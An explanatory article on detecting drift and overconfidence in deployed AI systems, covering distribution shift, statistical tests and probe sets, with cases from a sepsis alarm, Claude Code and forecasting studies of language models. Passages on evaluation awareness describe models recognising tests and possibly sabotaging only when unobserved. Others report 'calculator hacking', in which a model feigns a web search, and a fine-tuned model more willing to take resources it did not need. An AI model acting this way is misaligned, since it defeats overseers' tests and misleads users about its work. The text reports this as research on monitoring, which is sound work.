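# Detecting drift from a model's validated behaviour, and overconfidence in novel contexts

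## The basic ideas of drift, novelty and confidence

People who deploy an AI system usually rely on an earlier test of it. For example, a hospital compares a classifier's warnings with what happened to a few thousand past patients, and a software company runs a coding agent on a set of programming tasks. The results form a validated baseline, which is the system's measured behaviour on stated inputs and in a stated configuration. Drift is a departure of the system's current behaviour or error rate from that baseline, whatever the cause. Overconfidence is a related problem in which a system keeps assigning high probabilities to its decisions in situations where many of them are wrong. Few organisations routinely monitor for either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare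 tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9% had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### A sepsis alarm and a coding agent

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial classifier that scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attributed the model's spurious alerts to a change in the patients, which had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the model flagged 9% of patients per day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19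 case and 21% three weeks after it.

The alert count alone is not enough to tell whether the model was failing. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the number of patients had dropped from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come to 14% of the smaller total. The rest of the rise in the percentage came from 410 additional alerts a day among patients who were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from these figures how many of the 410 were correct.

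Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding software (system prompt, memory, tools, settings) that shapes what the model does. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The API, which other programs use to reach the same models, was unaffected.

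An input is whatever the system receives before it decides, such as a patient's temperature and blood results for the sepsis system, or a developer's request and the files and error messages read so far for the coding agent. The decision is the system's output, which is an alert for sepsis and an edit or a command for code. The label is the correct answer, used to score the decision. For sepsis, it may arrive days later. For code, it may be whether a test passes, though sometimes there is no single correct answer.

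Loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was, given its label. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that was trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 and then scored patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis than it would have in 2008–2010, and it wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 who did not. If every mistake counts as 1, the total loss rose by 8. If a missed case counts as 20 and a false alarm still counts as 1, it rose by 27. How much a system has worsened therefore depends partly on how much weight we choose to give each kind of mistake.

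A probability distribution, finally, gives how often each input, each label and each combination of the two turns up.

### Four things that can change under one name

A product can keep its name and its logo while something underneath it moves.

A model's inputs can change when the patients do, for example when an urban hospital buys rural practices and begins to admit different patients. They can also change when the patients stay the same but the hospital records their data differently. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a mortality model that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital using it switched its data-management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements in a subtly different way.

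The correct answers can change too. Medical bodies redefine diseases, and a function call that was correct last month can cause an error in a new version of a programming library.

The model or its harness can change. On March 4, for example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times, and it reversed the decision on April 7. On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Following complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on April 20.

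Lastly, the context built up within a session can change what an agent does next, which doesn't happen with a classifier that scores each patient record from scratch. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made past edits. On March 26, Anthropic shipped an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The bug was in the harness and its effect lasted through the session, but a fresh conversation with the same model and the same first request would have looked normal.

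These causes overlap in practice. Anthropic's three changes reached different users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company's own evaluations did not reproduce it at first. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists retrieval systems, tools and user feedback as other places where a deployed language model's behaviour can shift.

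### Covariate, label and concept shift

A difference between the data a system was validated on and the data it now meets is a distribution shift. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the label, *p* for the distribution at validation and *q* for the present one. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each label given the input, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability of each input given the label. Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves another fixed.

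Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes, *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but the label probabilities for any given input stay the same, *q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*). The hospital with the newly acquired rural practices is an example, provided that rural and urban patients with the same record have the same risk.

Under **label shift**, the frequencies of the answers change, *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), but the distribution of inputs for each answer does not, *q*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use in January, when it flags 5%. Pneumonia is more common in January but looks the same on an X-ray. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example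 of a dengue outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms do not change.

**Concept shift** is a change in which answer is correct for a given input, so that *q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*(*y*|*x*) even if the inputs stay the same. For example, when the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups for hospital billing, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and reported mortality among those patients fell, according to research that Finlayson and colleagues summarise. A patient with the same chart could now receive a diagnosis that nobody would have recorded before.

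Label shift is harder to distinguish from concept shift than the definitions suggest, because it usually changes *p*(*y*|*x*) too. Lipton and colleagues consider a classifier whose only input is cough. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 100 of 100,000 patients have pneumonia in August, 80 of them cough, and so do 9,990 of the others, so a coughing patient has a 0.8% chance of pneumonia. If 5,000 of 100,000 patients have it in January, the counts become 4,000 and 9,500, and the chance rises to 30%. This is still label shift because *p*(*x*|*y*), the share of pneumonia patients who cough, has not changed.

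Real events need not fit any of the three types. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a residual class in its taxonomy for everything else, and April 2020 probably belongs there, since both the patients and the meaning of a fever changed. The classification also depends on what the system measures. If the sepsis model had included a COVID-19 test result among its inputs, it might have faced mostly covariate shift, because many more patients would have tested positive but each would have had much the same risk as any other patient with a positive test. Without the test result, the same events look like a change in what a fever means.

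By definition, pure concept shift changes the correct answers but leaves the inputs unchanged, so it cannot be detected from the inputs alone. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of every cat becoming a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the photographs stay the same. Detecting the shift requires new labels or an assumption about how the answers can change.

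### Confidence, reliability and novelty

A system's confidence is the probability it assigns or states that its own decision is right. Its reliability is the share of its decisions that are right in a given context. The system is calibrated when the two agree.

The cough classifier shows how confidence and reliability can differ. In August it decides "no pneumonia" for every coughing patient, with a confidence of 99.2%, and it is right 99.2% of the time. In January it applies the same formula to the same input, a cough, so its confidence is still 99.2%. But 30% of coughing patients now have pneumonia, so its reliability has dropped to 70%. The system computes confidence from the input, but its reliability also depends on conditions in the world, and nothing in the computation detects that those conditions have changed.

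This happened with familiar inputs, since the August data included many coughing patients. A novel input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in training and validation. It adds a separate difficulty because the system had few or no examples from which to learn the right answer. When a Vietnamese hospital started using an X-ray classifier, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal images caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

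Novelty probably doesn't explain all of the drop in F1. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the hospital's test set, and F1 falls with that share even if the classifier's accuracy on normal and on abnormal images stays the same. By a rough calculation, the smaller share alone would lower F1 to about 0.74, which is about half of the drop. This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on normal and abnormal images, and that the original F1 was measured at the training set's proportions.

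Skin-image classifiers show a similar loss. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 competition went from 82.0% balanced accuracy on familiar images to 58.8% on a more varied set, with particular difficulty on diagnoses absent from training. These figures measure reliability but do not show whether the algorithm's confidence also fell. This matters because a system whose confidence falls can abstain, meaning it declines to decide and hands the case to a person. For language models, Xie similarly distinguishes confidence, which comes from token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers, from validity, which is whether a statement of uncertainty means what it should under the conditions of use.

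### Shift without drift, and drift without shift

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. Some use "data drift" for any change in the inputs, others only for a gradual one. Distinguishing a change in the data from a change in the system's performance is useful because either can occur without the other.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that compared both the images and the classifier's outputs picked up the change after a delay. Although the inputs had shifted, the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed roughly level. That figure pools 14 conditions and could hide changes in single ones, whose scores moved more than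 the pooled scores in the team's simulated shifts.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by altering an X-ray classifier's internal representation of the images only in directions that its last layer ignores. This kept every output the same to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

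Even specialists find it hard to predict which changes will harm a model's performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used a detector that found no shift in the data when two Toronto hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin blood test for diagnosing heart attacks, although this change is a standard worry because it alters what a positive result means. The detector did find a shift when another hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran (blood tests for heart failure and clotting), and a mortality model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A shift like this, which raises error or loss above a tolerated level, is called harmful.

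Claude Code is an example of the opposite case. Suppose a developer had submitted the same request on the same files on March 3 and again on March 5. By the second date, the harness was setting the model's effort to medium by default. A detector that monitored what users typed would have missed this change.

### Hypothesis tests, false alarms and power

Every drift detector has to distinguish real change from chance differences between samples. The standard tool is the hypothesis test, which starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed. The analyst computes a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the old and new data diverge, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

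Suppose a classifier has a validated error rate of 10%, and a rule raises an alarm if 16 or more of its next 100 decisions are wrong. If the true rate is still 10%, chance alone produces 16 or more errors about 4% of the time. This is the probability of a false alarm, or type I error. If the true rate has risen to 15%, the rule raises an alarm only 43% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability of detecting a real change. The remaining 57% is the probability of a miss, or type II error. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. A larger sample can reduce misses without adding false alarms. With 1,000 decisions and an alarm at 117 or more errors, the false-alarm probability is again about 4%, but the power exceeds 99%.

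Sample size has the same effect on real images. Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of men among the X-rayed patients and calculated the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. Analysts commonly raise an alarm when it is below 0.05. With 500 images it never fell below 0.1, and with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 only after the proportion of men had risen by 40%. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of stability unless somebody has worked out the detector's power.

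Repeating the test causes a different problem, because each run adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team runs the 100-decision test every week on independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 88%, even if nothing changes. Sequential tests are designed to control this risk, but they must also keep a short detection delay, which is the time between a harmful change and its alarm.

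The choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the threshold. Dolin and colleagues separate two. One holds that the data distribution is the same as before. The other holds that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance τ:

$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau$$

where *M* is a score such as accuracy, measured before deployment at *t*₀ and after it at *t*₁. With enough data the first null will fall to differences too small for any patient to notice. The second addresses harm directly, but it needs labels, which in a hospital are often late, expensive or missing.

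### Origins

These methods are older than machine learning. Walter Shewhart's 1931 book set out control charts for factory production, which track a measurement over time and signal when it jumps outside its normal range. E. S. Page's 1954 paper on continuous inspection described a method that adds up small deviations, so that a slight but persistent change eventually shows. Later work on change-point detection mainly tries to balance false alarms against delay in detection. Schlimmer and Granger coined the term "concept drift" in 1986, in work on a learning algorithm named STAGGER. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) identifies three later peaks of interest, around 1998, around 2004 and from 2007 on, the last driven by growing streams of data and cheaper computing. That literature mostly assumed a stream of labelled inputs and a predictor that had to keep up with it, which is a poor fit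 for a coding agent whose own harness changes from week to week.

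## What a record of good decisions establishes

A hospital that tested a classifier last year and a software company that tested a coding agent in the spring both tend to infer that because the system was reliable when tested, it is reliable now. That follows only if there were enough trials to reveal the failure rate that matters, the trials came from the same distribution as today's cases, the system in use is the one that was tested, and it behaves the same way under test as it does in use. A bigger test helps only with the first of these conditions.

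### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system makes *n* decisions and all of them are right. The obvious estimate of its failure rate, failures divided by trials, is zero. As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, that is probably too optimistic, and an upper bound is more useful. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

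$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, more than 95% of tests of this length would have turned up at least one failure, so a clean test supports 95% confidence that the rate is lower. (That is a statement about how often such tests mislead. A 95% probability that this particular system is below the bound would require some prior opinion about it.)

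By this rule, 3,000 decisions without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.1%. Demonstrating a much lower rate takes far more evidence. American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that an autonomous car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a fatality (3 divided by that rate), which Bishop and colleagues quote as the classical requirement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

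The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If 1% of the 3,000 decisions concerned an unusual kind of case, such as a rare fracture, the test included only 30 of them. Thirty trials without a failure bound the failure rate for that kind of case at only about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). If the system gets 9.5% of the unusual cases wrong and everything else right, its overall failure rate is 0.095%, just within the 0.1% bound. If the unusual cases then grow from 1% of the work to 20%, the overall failure rate rises to 1.9%, twenty times what it was, although neither the model nor the correct answer to any case has changed. To bound the failure rate for unusual cases at 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 of them, which means 300,000 decisions at their natural frequency or a sample that deliberately includes more of them.

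Independence between trials is hard to guarantee. Three thousand edits by a coding agent in one repository may count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, since a quirk of that repository can help or hurt all of them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the assumption of independence approximate at best for a car's successive decisions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which, once independence is in doubt, additional clean tests eventually reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify. This is probably because strongly correlated trials could also produce a very long clean run. The paper's exception is a system simple enough that it may have no faults at all, such as a reactor protection system that the assessor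 is already 70% sure is fault-free.

Someone also has to decide which decisions were good. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked. Many logs record only that the monitor failed, not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. The paper shows that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

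### Carrying a record into a changed environment

Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they argue from its past service. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts this argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this wastes evidence. A small change occasionally ruins a system's reliability, but usually it just makes the old record somewhat less relevant, and it is hard to work out how much less.

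They use conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it on the evidence. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the result is the lowest confidence that any prior compatible with those beliefs would give.

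Take an autonomous car whose makers are 90% sure that it causes at most one death per 10 billion miles. They want to be 95% sure of a much weaker claim, at most one per 100 million. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at the top of the believed range and the other 10% just above the limit, where clean miles have the most trouble ruling it out. After *n* clean miles, the makers need

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-10})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-10})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-8})^n} = 0.95$$

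which gives *n* ≈ 75.5 million. The rule of three would ask for 300 million. The saving comes entirely from the makers' initial 90%, so it is only as good as their reasons for that figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had been through expensive verification.

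Now suppose the car has driven in city A and its makers want to use it in city B. They hold the same 90% belief about each city, and they are 95% sure that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. With no record from A, they need the same 75.5 million clean miles in B. Under the formula that Salako and colleagues derive, they need about 17 million if the car has driven 460 million clean miles in A. But if it has driven 10 billion clean miles in A, they need about 112 million in B, which is more than they need with no record from A.

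The reversal happens because the makers allowed a 5% chance that the car is worse in B without saying how much worse it could be. The most pessimistic prior therefore includes a car that is almost perfect in A and just over the limit in B. That car is more likely to drive ten billion clean miles in A than one that causes a death every 10 billion miles in both cities, so the clean record increases the doubt about B. Makers who find this absurd have to state a further belief about how the car's safety in A relates to its safety in B, and give evidence for it.

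*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a change from winter to summer. The car and the city stay the same, but the share of hazardous driving scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. With 200 clean summer scenarios alone, the assessor's confidence in the safety claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The old record would be worth much less if the change were from summer to winter, because the assessor could not honestly claim that the new conditions were no worse.

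All of these calculations are for a system that does not change. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that if upgrades are frequent, their model is valid only for the short periods between them, unless the developer can show convincingly that the changes did not reduce safety. For a hosted language model, an upgrade includes any change to the harness, such as the changes that led to the complaints about Claude Code.

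Even if a system is never upgraded, a clean record supports confidence in only a limited amount of further operation. If an assessor is 92% sure in advance that the system has no dangerous faults, a period of clean operation supports 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be clean. If the assessor is 50% sure in advance, the same confidence extends to only a fifth as much operation as in the clean period. These multiples are amounts of use, so they cover less calendar time when use is growing. For a fleet that adds cars at a constant rate, the five-fold multiple means that one clean year supports confidence in about the next seventeen months, rather than the next five years.

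### Forecasting a new model from old conversations

Before a developer releases a new language model, its record of real use comes from the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in July, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to forecast how a new model would behave in use. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tools. The team used the share of bad replies in each category as the forecast, then graded real traffic the same way after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded Enterprise and API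 traffic and conversations with attached files.

One rival method used "challenging prompts", real requests that had provoked misbehaviour before. The team compared it with simulation on categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they drew no violations from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, simulation still does better, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10, but this is a very small sample.

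A simpler baseline was harder to beat. It relies only on the old model's track record, forecasting that the new model will misbehave exactly as often. Before seeing the results, the team preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would outperform this baseline, but the data for GPT-5.4 did not support it (*p* = 0.66). Simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The old record is therefore a good guide for categories that change little, but a developer does not know in advance which ones those will be.

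The preregistered forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not fully prospective. After the model's release, the team improved its simulation and filed new forecasts, though no one on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected errors in the comparison data, so it does not treat its statistically significant win over the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.047) as confirmatory.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of a simulated deployment of that model found it. The method could therefore have revealed the problem, even though it badly underestimated how common it would be for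 GPT-5.4.

To find the source of the errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment. If the simulated rate still differs from the real one, the difference must come from the simulated environment, for example because a tool responds differently. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently on its own conversations than on its predecessor's, the inputs have changed. The largest errors came mostly from the environment, and changes in prompts between these releases caused less error. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that its sampling software differed from the production version, and has since fixed this.

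A replica is harder to build for agents, because their tools read and change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model tried to pick the real session from a pair. When the imitating model had no extra information, the judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

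Outsiders do not have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better.

Even a large simulation will probably miss a very rare disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. It has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If it does not appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per million on its rate, thirty times the true rate.

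### When a model can recognise a test

It is safe to assume that a sepsis classifier behaves the same way under test as in use, because it computes a score from a patient's record and has no information about why somebody is asking for it. A language model may have plenty of such information. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, or its tendency to mention this unprompted. It weakens a baseline because the test may measure different behaviour from the model's behaviour in use. Suppose a model avoids sabotage whenever its context looks like a test. Three thousand clean test runs bound its rate of sabotage in such contexts at 0.1%, but even another 30,000 runs of the same kind would give no bound for other contexts.

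Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In tests of alignment, GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. The rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, which is probably the best reason to prefer replayed conversations to invented ones.

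The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make invented scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates cues in the environment, such as implausible tool responses, from cues in the task itself. The researchers built an imitation of Claude Code and ran it on tasks that the institute's staff had given to the real Claude Code. The best model they tested could tell the imitation from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used the imitation for scenarios in which a model working inside an AI company had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Every model they asked rated those scenarios as more test-like than real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in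 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

Cues in the task may undermine a test less than cues in the environment. A model that is suspicious of a certain kind of request in a test should also be suspicious of it in real use, so the test still represents that use. This holds only if the real tasks match the test tasks, and companies have probably not yet given models many of the high-stakes tasks that worry evaluators most.

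A model may also recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They accept that the models may have had no tendency to sabotage, or may attempt it only when confident that nobody would catch them. Williams and colleagues found some sign that GPT-5.2's reasoning about being tested influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

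### What people infer from a model's successes

Users also generalize from a model's record to tasks nobody has tested it on. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people do this. Survey respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, with questions from 79 tasks, and trained a small model to predict when people would revise their estimates.

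They used those predictions to estimate what people would expect of eight language models after seeing a single answer, and scored the expectations against the models' real answers. For a user who will rely on a model once it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99%, the score penalises misplaced trust much more heavily, and GPT-4 came last at 0.379. The reversal is small, since the best model at that level scored only 0.392, and it rests on predicted beliefs instead of people's actual choices. These are also old models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. Somebody who had seen only the first answer would reasonably have trusted it with the second puzzle.

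People may misjudge a model in this way because they judge it as they would a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw an agent's performance on one task predicted its performance on another well for humans but poorly for language models. It also cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto the model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls the step from success on a narrow task to broad competence a fallacy of composition. The step is often reasonable for people, because many human skills draw on general abilities that carry over to other tasks. The paper suggests that people make the same assumption about a model when they treat it as human-like.

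If people judge models by human standards of difficulty, a mistake on an easy task should reduce their trust in a model more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect may exist.

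The number of failures affected participants' bids, but less than it should have. Those who saw one failure in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. For someone indifferent to risk, those bids imply expected success rates of 54% and 42%, but participants had seen the tool succeed 90% and 50% of the time. Self-doubt may explain part of the gap, because participants had to write their own prompts in the second phase. Even so, a 40-point difference in the tool's record changed their implied expectations by only 12 points.

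## Change in a model's decisions on the same inputs

Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a model is still reliable. A more direct check is to resend a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, and compare the model's new outputs with its earlier ones. Because the inputs stay the same, a systematic difference in the outputs must come from the model's weights, its harness or the servers that run it. The comparison needs no labels, so a developer can run it daily, even on questions to which nobody knows the answers. Without labels, though, it shows only that the system has changed, not whether it has become worse.

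The configuration behind a model's name can change while the name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI's API returned with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. They sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times under each of six model names between March and May 2026. The API returned at least 37 different codes for every name, including names with a fixed release date, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of the replies under any name. Many of these backend changes probably have no visible effect, so users have to examine the replies to find out whether behaviour has changed.

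### The share of changed decisions

The simplest statistic is the share of probe inputs whose outcome differs between two versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, write it as

$$D = \Pr_x\,[\,g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\,]$$

where *g* assigns each request *x* an outcome, such as answering, abstaining or authorising an action. Suppose a customer-service agent decides the same 1,000 refund requests before and after an update, and approves 200 each time. The approval rate has not moved. But if 40 requests went from approved to refused and another 40 went the other way, *D* is 8%, and the staff have 80 cases to inspect.

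*D* does not show whether those 80 new decisions are better or worse, and it weights them equally, however serious a mistake would be. Abbas and colleagues also point out that *D* misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version told customers they had 30 days to return an item and the new one tells them 14, both replies count as "answer" and *D* is zero. They therefore recommend scoring correctness as well.

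A probe set also tests a model only in the configuration used for the test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. For one version, 75% of the training answers were subtly harmful; for the other, all were correct. Kaplan then asked both versions whether they would take resources or access that their task did not require. The harmfully trained version declined 30.4 percentage points less often with reasoning switched off, but only 1.2 points less often with it on, which is within the noise. A team that ran its probes only with reasoning on would have missed the difference, and operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

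### Why one different answer means little

A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. If it approves a certain request 60% of the time, two runs will give different decisions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though neither the model nor the request has changed.

The forum post *the name is not the model* describes a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro on June 11 and June 14, 2026, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. The model complied with 57 requests each time, but 36 individual decisions flipped, 18 in each direction, so *D* is 36% even though the compliance rate did not change. In later runs on the same dated version of the model, it complied with 35, 39 and then 19 requests. The fall from 57 to 19 is about six standard errors, far too large to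 be explained by random sampling, but the post does not establish which part of the system changed.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report in *Test Before You Deploy* that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one of them the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure. This is weak evidence, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and also found that replies to the same prompt sometimes passed every check in one run and failed in another.

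Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In 40 such comparisons, each with 180 questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A measured change between versions is credible only if it clearly exceeds this noise.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most probable token, which removes most of the randomness but also hides some changes. For example, if a model goes from approving a request 60% of the time to approving it 90% of the time, its most probable answer stays the same. We have to compare distributions of answers to detect this change.

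### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

Drops as small as the 3% that Anthropic measured on one Claude Code evaluation are hard to detect. For example, a developer would need to run many tasks to notice that a coding agent's success rate had fallen from 70% to 67%.
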